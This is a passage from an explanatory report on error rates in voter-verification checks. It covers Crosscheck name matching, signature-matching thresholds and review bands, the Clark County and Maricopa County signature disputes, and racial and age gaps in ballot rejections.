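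A September 2026 Supreme Court order gave states access to the overhauled system. Stephen Richer, who formerly ran voter registration in Maricopa County, Arizona, and now writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expected a modest effect on election administration and perhaps a small improvement in the rolls (*Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, 2026). Election experts interviewed for News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) also expected little immediate impact. The election was five weeks away, and federal law restricts mass removals from the rolls in the 90 days before a federal election.

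In a congressional district with 500,000 registered voters, a rate of 18 flags per 100,000 would mean 90 people flagged, about 20 of them citizens. Removing all 90 would rarely change an election result, but the 20 or so citizens would wrongly lose their registration.

### Crosscheck and coincidental matches

The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck programme produced wrong flags because it often linked two different people, whereas SAVE mostly finds the right person's old record. Kansas ran Crosscheck for a group of states that wanted to find people registered or voting in more than one of them. The programme compared the states' rolls and flagged pairs of records with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

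The arithmetic is the same as for a common name on a single list. If 1,000 voters in one state and 2,000 in another share a name, they form 2 million pairs. With evenly spread birth dates, each pair would have one chance in 21,900 of sharing one, so about 91 pairs would share a birth date. Real birth dates are more clustered because first names go in and out of fashion. If everyone with that name were born within the same twenty years, the expected number would triple to about 274.

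The same method works for entire rolls. Suppose 25 states each have 4 million voters, and one in 300,000 random pairs of voters shares a full name. Taking one voter from each of two states gives 16 trillion possible pairs. About 53 million of those pairs share a name, and about 2,400 also share a birth date. The 25 states form 300 pairs of states, so the programme would flag roughly 730,000 pairs of different people. Doubling the number of states would roughly quadruple the coincidences but only double the number of voters, so a larger programme would be worse at finding double votes.

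The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common double voting is. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election. Their audit suggested that small errors in electronic voting records might account for some of these apparent double votes, so the true rate may be lower. At one in 4,000, the 100 million voters in the example would include 25,000 double voters. Even if the programme caught all of them, about 97 percent of its flagged pairs would be wrong.

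Goel and colleagues also used data from states that shared Social Security numbers to test a proposal to cancel the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date. They found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. In most of the matching pairs, nobody had voted twice, so cancelling a registration could block a legitimate vote without preventing a double vote.

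Matching on another field would remove most of the coincidences. The last four digits of a Social Security number have 10,000 possible values, so requiring them to agree would cut the 730,000 chance matches to about 73. But a missing or mistyped digit would then hide a real double voter.

Without the extra field, an office can still use the rarity of the name. If only two voters in each state have a particular name, there are four possible pairs across the two states, and a birth date would match by chance for only about one such name in 5,500. A match on name and birth date is therefore much stronger evidence that two records belong to the same person when the name is rare than when it is the common name shared by the 3,000 voters, but Crosscheck's rule flagged both alike.

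## Where should the threshold be set, and which cases should people see?

An office can change its wrong-flag share by moving the threshold. If it demands stronger evidence before flagging a case, it raises fewer wrong flags but misses more of the cases it is looking for. The right setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on how many doubtful cases the staff have time to examine.

### What moving the threshold does

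Suppose a signature-matching system has scored 15 envelopes. The voters themselves signed ten, which scored 34, 48, 55, 62, 68, 74, 81, 86, 90 and 95. Other people signed the remaining five, which scored 12, 25, 38, 52 and 71. The office accepts any envelope that scores at or above the threshold and, for now, rejects the rest. The last two columns of the table count the less serious kind of mistake as 1 and the more serious kind as 10.

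| Threshold | Genuine envelopes rejected | Non-genuine envelopes accepted | Cost if a false rejection is ten times as bad | Cost if a false acceptance is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 30 |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 22 | 22 |
| 60 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 31 | 13 |
| 75 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 60 | 6 |

Each higher threshold stops one more non-genuine envelope and turns away at least one more voter. No setting avoids both mistakes, because two of the non-genuine envelopes scored higher than two of the genuine ones. Better software or reference records could separate the two groups of scores, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. From this table, an office that mainly wants to avoid turning away voters would choose 30, and one that mainly wants to stop impostors would choose 75.

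### The cost rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let *p* be the probability that the item is not genuine, *C_r* the cost of a false rejection and *C_a* the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting the item is a mistake only if it is genuine, so the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − *p*)*C_r*. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is not genuine, so the expected cost of accepting is *pC_a*. Rejecting is the better choice when *pC_a* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C_r*, which rearranges to:

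*p* > *C_r* / (*C_r* + *C_a*)

If a false rejection and a false acceptance are equally bad, the office should reject any match that is more likely than not to be false. If a false rejection is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent, and if it is a hundred times as bad, to about 99 percent. If a false acceptance is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9 percent.

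The threshold depends only on how harmful a wrong acceptance is relative to a wrong rejection. An election office can therefore decide how many non-genuine ballots it would accept to avoid rejecting one real voter, without putting a price on a vote. The answer can differ between tasks. A benefits agency can often recover a wrong payment, but a family that wrongly loses a payment may miss the rent.

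The harm from a false rejection also depends on what happens next. In 2020, Mississippi, Texas and a few other states threw out ballots with mismatched signatures without giving the voter a chance to respond, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project. Genuine voters there lost their vote if officials wrongly judged their signature a mismatch. Where the office writes to the voter before rejecting a ballot, a wrong flag usually does less harm, so it can be reasonable to send the letter on weaker evidence of a mismatch than the final rejection requires.

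A 91 percent threshold is hard to reach with signature evidence when forgeries are rare. Suppose one envelope in 10,000 has a false signature. To raise that probability to 91 percent, the evidence would have to be about 100,000 times as likely to come from a false signature as from a genuine one. The forensic examiners in Kam's signature experiment rejected 99.5 percent of false signatures and 7 percent of genuine ones, so a rejection was only about 14 times as likely for a false signature. Such a rejection would raise the probability from 0.01 percent to about 0.14 percent.

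An office that strictly followed the rule with these numbers would never reject a ballot on one signature comparison alone. It would need other evidence, such as the voter's reply to a letter, or several envelopes from one address in the same handwriting. But the calculation assumes the base rate is fixed. If people knew the office never acted on a mismatch, more of them might sign other people's ballots, so a low base rate is a better reason to set a high bar than to abandon the check.

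### Turning a score into a probability

The rule requires a probability, but most matching software produces only a score. To convert scores into probabilities, an office can collect signatures known to be genuine or imitated, such as those on envelopes that voters have confirmed and imitations that staff have written. It can then calculate the share of each group that falls within each range of scores.

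If 2 percent of genuine signatures and 30 percent of imitations score between 20 and 30, an imitation is 15 times as likely as a genuine signature to score in that range. The chance that an envelope with such a score has a false signature also depends on how common false signatures are.

| Share of signatures that are not genuine | Probability that one scoring 20 to 30 is not genuine |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many tests | 94% |
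| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |

A score that meets the 91 percent bar in the test falls far short of it in an election, so an office that copied its threshold from the test would confidently reject the envelope and nearly always be wrong to do so.

The figure of 15 must also come from local data, because scores depend on the pens, the envelopes and above all the reference records. Clark County, Nevada, used signature software in the 2020 election, and many of its reference records were poor images from the state's motor vehicles department. The trial court in *Law v. Whitmer* (2020), a lawsuit over the presidential result, found that the software could not recognise a signature in an image with fewer than 200 dots per inch, so staff had to review those envelopes. A failure to match caused by a poor scan is not evidence about who signed the envelope. An office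 should therefore calibrate scores from poor images separately, or leave them out.

The imitations are the weakest part of the exercise. A clerk copying a stranger's signature for a test may do it worse than a husband who has often seen his wife sign. If so, the calibration will make low scores look like stronger evidence of forgery, and high scores like stronger evidence of a genuine signature, than they are.

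### Two thresholds and a review band

An office can also use two thresholds, accepting cases above the higher one, rejecting cases below the lower one, and sending the review band between them to people. In 1970, C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, showed how to decide which cases a machine should leave undecided. Engineers call leaving a case undecided the reject option, a confusing name in an election office because the ballot is not rejected.

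Reviewing a case is worthwhile when it costs less than both accepting and rejecting the case automatically. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one case, and assume at first that the reviewer is always right. Reviewing then beats accepting when *p* is greater than *c*/*C_a*, and beats rejecting when *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*C_r*. Suppose a review takes two minutes, and the office considers a false acceptance as bad as wasting 1,000 minutes of staff time and a false rejection as bad as wasting 10,000. People should then see every case in which the probability of a false signature is between 0.2 percent and 99.98 percent.

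Under this rule, software could accept the safest envelopes, but its confidence would almost never be high enough to reject one. Washington's ban on automatic rejection and Clark County's practice of sending every low score to staff follow the same logic.

Once reviewers make mistakes, the band should shrink from the safe end. Let *t* be the time a review takes, *d* the share of non-genuine items the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of genuine items the reviewer wrongly rejects. Reviewing then beats accepting only when:

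*p* > (*t* + *wC_r*) / (*dC_a* + *wC_r*)

If the reviewer catches half the false signatures and wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine ones, the bar for review rises from 0.2 percent to 17 percent. Nearly all the expected harm from reviewing a genuine envelope comes from the chance that the reviewer will reject it, and very little from the two minutes spent. If four in five wrongly rejected voters can still get their ballots counted, the bar falls to about 4 percent. So an office should not assume that sending more envelopes to reviewers is the cautious choice, particularly if the reviewers are untrained or voters have little time to respond.

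### How staff time limits the band

The formula assumes an office can always buy more staff time. But election offices face deadlines, so a wider band usually means less time for each case.

Clark County received about 455,000 mail ballots in November 2020. The software accepted roughly 30 percent of the signatures and left the other 70 percent, about 318,000, to staff. Reviewing those would take about 880 hours at ten seconds each, or 10,600 hours at two minutes each. If better reference records had let the software accept 80 percent, the same 880 hours would have allowed 35 seconds for each remaining signature.

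Signature checks can run on a tight schedule in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. The Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Supervisors Tell Recorder to Reject Less Ballots With Bad Signatures* reported that voters returned over 116,000 mail ballots on the day of the November 2025 election. The county recorder, the elected official who oversees signature checks, said staff got through those ballots in 8.5 hours, according to Votebeat's *Arizona's Maricopa County reports higher rate of ballot rejections for mismatched signatures* (2025). A pair of workers examines each signature. At ten seconds a signature, the work would have required 38 pairs working without a break.

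Offices can also reduce the load by replacing the signature with better evidence. In November 2026, Arizona voters who dropped off a mail ballot on Election Day could show identification and skip the signature check. Hupka (2026) reported in *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?* that more than 75,000 did so, about a quarter of those who dropped off ballots that day. Officials disagreed about whether this made the count faster. At ten seconds per signature, it would have saved about 210 hours of checking across the state, which is modest. But unlike a lower threshold, the identification option shortens the queue without making the office accept weaker evidence.

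### The accepted cases that nobody sees

Clark County's software accepted about 136,000 signatures without human review. A voter whose signature is wrongly rejected may phone or return a form, but usually nobody reports a forgery that passes. An office that adjusts its threshold based on reported mistakes will therefore tend to lower it, whether or not forgeries are getting through. A public scare about fraud can lead the office to raise it with just as little evidence.

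The missing cases also make calibration harder. The office collects answers only about envelopes that scored below its threshold, so it has no local record of how many genuine voters a stricter threshold would flag.

Checking some accepted signatures would help. In 2022, Maricopa County rechecked 2 percent of the signatures its workers approved, according to Votebeat. The same share of the 136,000 signatures that Clark County's software accepted would be about 2,700. If staff found nothing wrong with any of those, the office could be 95 percent confident that staff would question no more than about 150 of the 136,000. The check would still miss forgeries good enough to fool both the software and the staff.

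### Clark County's setting of 40

Washington State prescribes the confidence level, but Clark County, Nevada, chose its own in 2020. The county bought a ballot-sorting machine called Agilis from Runbeck, an election services company. The machine ran Parascript's signature software, scored signatures from 1 to 100, and came with the threshold preset at 50. Runbeck recommended no setting and advised its customers to run their own tests. The county tested the machine before the June primary, chose 40, and kept that setting for November after more tests.

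The setting of 40 was only a cut-off on the vendor's scale. The trial court found that it did not mean a signature was 40 percent likely to be genuine, or that the machine would accept 40 percent of ballots. The public knows the setting and the share of signatures the machine accepted because officials and a witness for the vendor testified under oath. The court's findings about the machine describe the county's tests but not the results. They also omit how many false signatures the county was prepared to accept at 40, which a voter would need to know to judge the choice.

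Republicans challenged the machine three times within weeks. Voter Fred Kraus, the Trump campaign and the state party sued first. Judge James Wilson rejected their case on October 29 after a day-long hearing, and on November 3 the Nevada Supreme Court refused to halt the machine while they appealed. The campaign and officials then negotiated a settlement that gave observers more access to another part of the count and left the machine running, according to the *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino* (2020), which Nevada's deputy solicitor general filed in the next case.

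The plaintiffs in that federal case asked the court to order clerks to check every ballot themselves. They sued on November 5 and lost their request for an injunction the next day, according to Ohio State University's *U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada (2:20-cv-02046)*. The judge saw "little to no evidence" that the machine was wrongly verifying signatures, The Nevada Independent reported. In December, the Nevada Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of *Law v. Whitmer*, which Republican candidates for presidential elector had brought.

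In these decisions, the judges ruled that the challengers had not proved a violation of the law or any harm, but they did not establish that 40 was the right setting. Judge Wilson noted that nobody had presented evidence that the setting had let a fraudulent ballot through. Such evidence would have been hard to find, since staff did not review the signatures that the machine accepted.

Testimony from Jeff Ellington about Runbeck's machine suggests that the lowered setting mattered less than either side implied. He said that any setting between 15 and 85 would give much the same results, because the number of accepted signatures changes sharply only near the ends of the scale. If so, few envelopes scored between 40 and 50, and lowering the threshold from the preset affected few ballots. The county could have confirmed this by publishing how many envelopes scored in that range.

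Ellington also attributed the low acceptance rate to poor reference images. Zunino's declaration gives a more flattering explanation, that the software accepts only the most precise matches. Both may be partly true, but a machine that can't read many of its reference images will send most envelopes to staff however strict its setting. Staff initially rejected 6,864 signatures as mismatches, about 2 percent of those the machine sent them. A flag from this machine was therefore weak evidence of a mismatch, and even weaker evidence of forgery.

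Staff in Washoe County, which did not use the machine, initially rejected 1.53 percent of mail ballots for mismatched signatures, compared with 1.51 percent in Clark County. If the software had been accepting many signatures that people would have questioned, Clark's rate should have been noticeably lower, unless its staff were stricter or its voters' signatures varied more. The comparison is mildly reassuring about obvious mismatches but provides no evidence about skilful forgeries, which staff in both counties would have missed.

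### What the public makes of thresholds

Setting a threshold means weighing two kinds of harm, so voters might reasonably expect a say in it. *Signed, Sealed, Counted?*, a set of survey experiments in *Political Research Quarterly*, found that people have no clear idea how confident a system should be before an office rejects a ballot. Respondents trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally. When a check went wrong, they blamed election officials more than algorithms, although this depended on the kind of mistake and on their party.

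People probably can't have a firm view about a confidence level without knowing its error rates. They might answer more readily if researchers asked how many false ballots they would accept to avoid rejecting one genuine ballot, which is the only number the cost rule needs. Officials have a reason to ask, because they will get most of the blame for either kind of error.

### Reviewers have thresholds too

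No two signatures by one person are identical, so a reviewer also has to decide how much difference is too much. Justin Heap, Maricopa County's recorder since 2025, described the task differently when he told the county's board of supervisors that "the signatures either match or they don't", according to *Arizona midterms begin with spotlight on largest county's controversial election system* (Kelety, 2026). Switching off the software leaves staff to decide how much difference to accept.

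Written rules try to define the reviewers' threshold. Nevada law allowed a rejection only if at least two employees agreed that a signature differed from the voter's known signatures in "multiple, significant and obvious respects". The guide for Arizona's county workers told them not to waste time explaining differences away, and to flag any signature they found themselves "laboring" over. When a reviewer is unsure, the Nevada wording favours accepting the signature, while the Arizona wording favours flagging it. The two rules apply at different stages, since a manager in Maricopa County would look at the flagged signature again. A low bar for a first flag makes sense if managers review flagged signatures carefully, but is dangerous if they mostly confirm the flags.

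Maricopa County's results show how hard it is to tell whether reviewers have changed their cut-off. The table combines figures from Votebeat's articles, including *Family fight*, with the 2026 count from Focal News' *Maricopa County Certifies Election After Record-Setting Count* (2026). The last rate assumes that as many people voted by mail in 2026 as in 2022, when turnout was similar.

| November election | Recorder | Rejected for mismatched signatures | Per 100,000 mail ballots |
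|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Adrian Fontes | 586 | about 30 |
| 2022 | Stephen Richer | 1,798 | about 140 |
| 2024 | Stephen Richer | 7,220 | about 396 |
| 2025, local | Justin Heap | 5,903 | about 838 |
| 2026 | Justin Heap | 6,089 | roughly 475 |

Richer made the process stricter before the 2022 election, after false claims of voter fraud and pressure from his own Republican Party. The office added training and further steps, and stopped using signature software because some Republicans objected to it. The number of rejections then tripled. The rejection rate rose even more, by more than fourfold, because fewer people vote in a midterm.

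Votebeat found that workers initially flagged just over 1 percent of signatures in both years, so reviewers do not seem to have become stricter. But voters fixed a smaller share of the problems in 2022. They fixed about 24,000 of 26,000 ballots with mismatched or missing signatures in 2020, compared with 15,500 of 18,500 in 2022. The county had up to 40 people contacting voters in 2020 and only five or six in 2022.

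The fall in cures doubled the share of flagged ballots that stayed rejected, from about 8 to 16 percent. This explains much of the fourfold rise in mismatches, but may not explain all of it. Managers may also have upheld more of the first reviewers' flags, or first reviewers may have become stricter without flagging more ballots. Richer gave first reviewers three reference signatures instead of one, which should have reduced wrong flags, so an unchanged flag rate could mean that they applied a stricter standard.

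### Pairs of reviewers and the dispute of November 2026

Heap replaced the single first reviewer with a pair from different parties, who look at each signature at the same time. Doubtful signatures go to a manager, who decides whether they need a third look. The rule for settling disagreements within the pair also acts as a threshold. If each reviewer would wrongly question 1 percent of genuine signatures, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will question 1.99 percent when either reviewer can send a signature on, but only 0.01 percent when both must agree. Two people sharing a screen influence each other, so the real gap is smaller, but the choice of rule could still matter more than training.

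The county first used the new process in the November 2025 election, without the usual mock election beforehand. The rejection rate was more than double that of 2024. Kate Brophy McGee, a supervisor, wrote to Heap that "Our voters were your first test sample." Other changes could each have raised the rate without any change in the reviewers' standards. Everyone voted by mail, including people who had not done so for years and had only one old signature on file. Voters had three days after the election to respond, compared with five in a federal election, and the county's Democratic Party made no effort to follow up with them.

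The argument resumed when the supervisors certified the 2026 midterms on November 18. Thomas Galvin, a Republican supervisor, was concerned that the rejection rate had more than tripled since 2022. *Despite smooth midterms, Valley election leaders still can't get along* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that Heap skipped the meeting and claimed at a separate event that the higher rate showed the check was working properly. Focal News quotes Heap as saying that no supervisor had come to look at the rejected signatures, which "don't match". Mark Stewart, another Republican supervisor, thought some bad signatures might have been accepted in 2022.

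Using 2022 as the baseline probably overstates how much Heap's process contributed to the rise. If the estimated rate for 2026 is about right, around three-quarters of the increase had already happened by 2024, under Richer. By then, a state law had cut the time for voters to respond from five business days to five calendar days. But the rate was somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2024 under the same deadline, so the new process may have added to it.

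A mismatch alone isn't enough to support Heap's defence, because a genuine voter's signature can fail to match. If all the extra rejections since 2022 were of ballots signed by somebody else, about one mail ballot in 300 would have been non-genuine, and the 2022 reviewers would have missed nearly all of them. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project found no evidence of widespread fraud in mail voting, including in 2020. People who sign for a relative may be more common than organised fraudsters, and Stewart could be right about some of them.

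The little direct evidence comes from 2022. Votebeat and the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting wrote to all 1,798 voters whose ballots the county had rejected for a mismatch, and 15 replied. In two cases, somebody else had signed the envelope (a daughter for her ill mother, and a mother for her son abroad). That is 13 percent, far below the 91 percent needed to justify rejection if a false rejection is ten times as bad as a false acceptance, and below the 50 percent needed if the two are equally bad. But with only 15 replies, possibly from atypical voters, the true share could be much higher or lower.

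Brophy McGee had already asked Heap after the 2025 election to lower the rejection rate. Reviewers could do that immediately by accepting more signatures, including more false ones. Hiring more people to contact voters would also lower the rate, because staff could confirm which signatures are genuine.

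## Why are some groups rejected more often than others?

A county's overall rejection rate is an average across groups of voters with very different rates. In Washington State's general elections from 2020 to 2024, counties rejected 0.9 percent of ballots from White voters, 1.3 percent from Black voters, and 1.5 percent from Hispanic and Asian voters. The gap between age groups was much wider. Counties rejected 3.4 percent of general election ballots and 4.1 percent of primary ballots from voters aged 18 to 25, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 percent from voters aged 66 and over. Allard and colleagues calculated these rates from the state's ballot records.

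Washington does not record voters' race, so the researchers used surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each voter belongs to each group. This works well for Hispanic and Asian voters but less well for telling Black voters from White ones, who often share surnames. Allard and colleagues say that mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out in the totals, which is true of head counts but may not be true of gaps between groups. Suppose 1,000 voters share a surname and a neighbourhood that give each an even chance of being Black or White. Half of any rejections will be counted for each group, and the estimate will show no gap even if every rejected voter was Black. The true gap between Black and White voters is therefore probably wider than the estimate.

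### Mismatched signatures and late ballots

Counties reject ballots for lateness as well as for signature problems, and deciding whether a ballot is late takes almost no judgement. The table gives the percentage of ballots that Washington counties rejected for each reason.

| Group | Mismatch, general elections | Late, general elections | Mismatch, primaries | Late, primaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
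| White | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Black | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Hispanic | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| Asian | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 2.56 | 0.53 | 2.33 | 1.45 |
| Aged 66 and over | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

In general elections, signature mismatches account for about three-quarters of the gap in rejection rates between Hispanic and White voters. In primaries, lateness contributes slightly more than mismatches do, and better signature checking would not prevent late ballots. *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more voters miss the deadline in primaries because these elections get less news coverage and fewer reminders.

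The youngest voters were 28 times as likely as the oldest to have a general election ballot rejected for a mismatch, but only about three times as likely to have one rejected for lateness. The mismatch rejection rate was 2.05 percent for voters who had registered their gender as "other", compared with 0.66 percent for men and 0.48 percent for women. Allard and colleagues note that people who transition may change their signatures. The "other" group is small, though, and may also be younger than average.

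### Three stages before a rejection

A voter loses a ballot to a signature check only if somebody flags the envelope, a second review confirms the flag, and the voter fails to cure the ballot. The rejection rate is the product of these three probabilities, so two groups can have the same rate for different reasons. This invented example follows 10,000 ballots from each of four groups.

| Group | Flagged | Flags confirmed | Confirmed flags not cured | Rejected |
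|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 200 | 40% | 40% | 32 |
| Flagged twice as often | 400 | 40% | 40% | 64 |
| Flags confirmed twice as often | 200 | 80% | 40% | 64 |
| Fails to cure twice as often | 200 | 40% | 80% | 64 |

Anyone who looked only at final rejections would see the same doubling in all three cases. Better reference signatures could help voters who are flagged too often, but would barely help those who never answer the letter.

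We can calculate this split from actual data in Washington. Allard and colleagues report how many flagged ballots counties accepted without sending the voter a notice, meaning that a second reviewer overturned the flag. The figures below combine primaries and general elections and include flags for missing signatures, which were about a quarter of the total.

| Group | Ballots flagged | Flags confirmed | Confirmed flags not cured | Ballots rejected over signatures |
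|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.5% | 84.8% | 47.0% | 0.6% |
| Black | 1.8% | 85.0% | 57.1% | 0.9% |
| Hispanic | 2.2% | 87.4% | 56.4% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 88.5% | 58.1% | 1.0% |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 5.2% | 89.3% | 59.5% | 2.8% |
| Aged 66 and over | 0.7% | 82.1% | 32.4% | 0.2% |

Hispanic voters had ballots rejected over signatures about 1.8 times as often as White voters. Counties flagged their signatures 1.5 times as often, and they were 1.2 times as likely to leave the problem unfixed after a flag was confirmed. The second review added only about 3 percent. For Black voters, higher flag rates and failure to fix confirmed flags contributed about equally to the gap. These ratios are approximate because the published flag rates have only one decimal place.

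Groups with the same flag rate can fare differently after their ballots are flagged. Metropolitan and non-metropolitan counties both flagged 1.6 percent of ballots, but second reviewers overturned 15 percent of flags in metropolitan counties and 9 percent elsewhere. Non-metropolitan voters made up for the stricter review by curing 59 percent of confirmed flags, compared with 50 percent in metropolitan counties.

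### How much of the racial gap is age?

Non-white voters are younger on average than White voters, so some of the racial gap must come from age. Herndon found age gaps within every racial group in California's 2022 general election. In the dissertation's abstract, Herndon writes that the racial gap is "largely driven by age", but the California chapter claims only that age explains at least part of it. Herndon did not estimate the share, but the county tables in the appendix give a good idea of it by listing the percentage of voters in each group whose ballots were rejected for a mismatch.

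| County | White, 18–24 | Latino, 18–24 | Asian, 18–24 | White, 65+ | Latino, 65+ | Asian, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Orange | 3.93 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Riverside | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Sacramento | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| San Diego | 3.49 | 3.57 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

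In Riverside County as a whole, officials rejected about 0.9 percent of Latino voters' signatures and 0.4 percent of White voters' signatures. The gap disappeared among voters under 25, but among those over 65, Latino and Asian voters had rejection rates roughly two to four times those of White voters. All the rates were low. Herndon estimated race from surnames and neighbourhoods, which may hide some of the differences among young voters.

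A rough calculation with Washington's figures supports the same conclusion. About 7 percent of the state's ballots came from voters aged 18 to 25, 27 percent from those aged 26 to 45, 34 percent from those aged 46 to 65, and 32 percent from older voters. If a younger electorate had shares of 15, 40, 32 and 13 percent, and counties treated each age group as they do now, they would reject 0.83 percent of its general election ballots for mismatch, against 0.54 percent for the state's actual age mix. The younger electorate's rate would be about 50 percent higher, with no difference in treatment by race. This gap is smaller than the real one between Hispanic and White voters, who had ballots rejected at rates of 0.96 and 0.50 percent. The hypothetical electorate is not an estimate for any group, and an even younger one would have a wider gap.

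Evidence from other states suggests that age is not the whole explanation. Georgia and Florida record the race that voters report, so researchers there do not have to guess it. Herndon cites a study of Georgia's 2018 election showing that officials rejected on-time ballots from Black, Latino and Asian voters more often than those from White voters, while rejection rates for the youngest and oldest voters were about the same. In Florida, racial gaps remained after researchers accounted for voting experience. In *Voting by Mail and Ballot Rejection*, Baringer, Herron and Smith (2020) did find a large age gap in Florida, where 5.4 percent of mail ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 were rejected in 2018, roughly eight times the rate for the oldest voters.

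### Reference signatures and software

Young voters' signatures are probably rejected mostly because they are still changing. A 22-year-old in Washington may have only one signature on file, which the licensing office captured when the voter was a teenager learning to drive. Older voters have had decades to settle on a signature and more chances to give the county good samples.

A similar problem may affect some older immigrants. In *La Follette v. Padilla*, a 2018 case about California's ballot rejections, the court said one reason a person's signature may vary is that their first language doesn't use Roman letters. This could explain the high rejection rates for older Asian voters in Herndon's tables, but nobody has tested it on those voters. Research on California's 2012 election also found more rejections among people who asked for ballot materials in a language other than English.

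The office that reviews a ballot can greatly affect the outcome. A White voter under 25 in Orange County was almost ten times as likely to have a ballot rejected for a signature mismatch as one in Sacramento County. Young people's handwriting surely does not differ that much between the two places, so the counties must differ in their reference records, cut-offs or efforts to reach voters. Published rejection rates can't show how much each of these contributes.

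Software could also create a gap if its developers trained it mostly on signatures unlike those of some voters. Vendors keep their training data and accuracy figures private, so outsiders can't check. In Washington, however, software can explain little of the gap. Herndon knows of only one county there, Pierce, that actively uses it to verify signatures.

### Do names sway reviewers?

Herndon and colleagues argue that reviewers' bias is the main cause of the gap in Washington. Across six general elections, counties rejected ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames 2.2 times as often for mismatch as ballots from voters with White surnames, but only 1.2 times as often for lateness. In nine heavily Hispanic counties in central Washington, the ratios were 3.1 and 1.3. The researchers reason that if inexperience or language explained the rejections, the gaps for mismatch and lateness would be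 about the same size.

The comparison with late ballots can't prove bias, because youth affects the two kinds of rejection differently. Even with unbiased reviewers, the invented younger electorate would have 1.5 times as many mismatches as the state but only 1.2 times as many late ballots. Voters can also cure a mismatch but not a late ballot, and Hispanic voters cure less often. The researchers had only final outcomes, so their mismatch ratio partly reflects this difference in cure rates. Age and cures might not account for the whole threefold gap, and bias may well explain some of the rest.

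Their online test of Washington residents, described earlier, measures bias more directly. Participants accepted 55.0 percent of the genuine pairs under Hispanic names and 60.5 percent of those under White names. With the sample weighted to resemble the state's electorate, the gap was 4.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.5 to 5.6).

The interval reflects the large number of participants but not the small number of signers. A different volunteer signed each of the 24 names, only nine of which were Hispanic. The researchers assigned the names at random, but a few volunteers with shaky handwriting could still have been given Hispanic names. If acceptance rates for individual pairs typically differed by 15 points from the average, chance would commonly produce a gap of about 6 points, as large as the one they found.

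Herndon avoided the problem in a second experiment, in which 787 White undergraduates at four universities judged four genuine pairs of illegible signatures. Each pair appeared at random under either a White name, such as James Sullivan, or a Black or Latino name, such as Jamal Spencer, so the handwriting was the same in both conditions. On average, the students accepted the pairs about equally often under both kinds of name. The dissertation's abstract says that the average layperson favours White signatures, but only the weaker first experiment supports that claim.

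Herndon measured how much more warmly each student rated White people than other groups. The wider this gap, the fewer signatures the student accepted under Black and Latino names. The statistical model predicts that the chance of accepting all four pairs under such names falls from 62 percent at one end of the scale to 15 percent at the other, but few students were near either end, so both figures are uncertain. The students were also told that the signatures came from a petition to expand health care for immigrants, which may have provoked hostility that a plain ballot envelope would not.

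Party loyalty may have a similar effect. Herndon cites a 2026 experiment by the political scientists Enrijeta Shino and Daniel Smith, who asked people to find the matching pair among eight signatures. Herndon reports that 39.4 percent of Trump supporters and 60.6 percent of other participants succeeded. The two figures add up to 100, so they may instead be each group's share of the people who succeeded.

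All these participants were laypeople who judged a handful of signatures without training or supervision. In Herndon's two experiments they rejected 40 to 60 percent of genuine pairs, while real reviewers reject about one in a hundred. A small bias could have a larger or smaller effect at that lower rate, and Herndon says the main limitation is the lack of tests on real election workers. Herndon is a research fellow at the UCLA Voting Rights Project, which joined a lawsuit against three Washington counties over their rejection of Latino voters' ballots. This doesn't justify dismissing the findings, but independent replication would be valuable.

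In Washington, second reviewers overturned 12.6 percent of flags on Hispanic voters and 15.2 percent of flags on White voters. If first reviewers had flagged Hispanic voters on weaker evidence, fair second reviewers should have overturned a larger share of those flags. Either Hispanic voters' flagged signatures differed from their references as much as White voters' did, or the second reviewers had the same bias as the first. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having reviewers judge the same envelopes again with the names covered.

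Officials have tended to attribute the gaps to voters. *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (Office of the Washington State Auditor, 2022) reviewed signature rejections in the 2020 general election. It concluded that the system worked effectively and that few voters lost ballots, but found higher rejection rates among young voters, rural voters and voters of colour, with the highest rate among Black voters. The auditor attributed the racial gap to "language or cultural barriers". Herndon and colleagues object that such explanations rarely come with compelling evidence. Language is an especially weak explanation for Black voters, most of whom grew up speaking English. The auditor also called signature checking "inherently subjective" and acknowledged that experienced reviewers can disagree.

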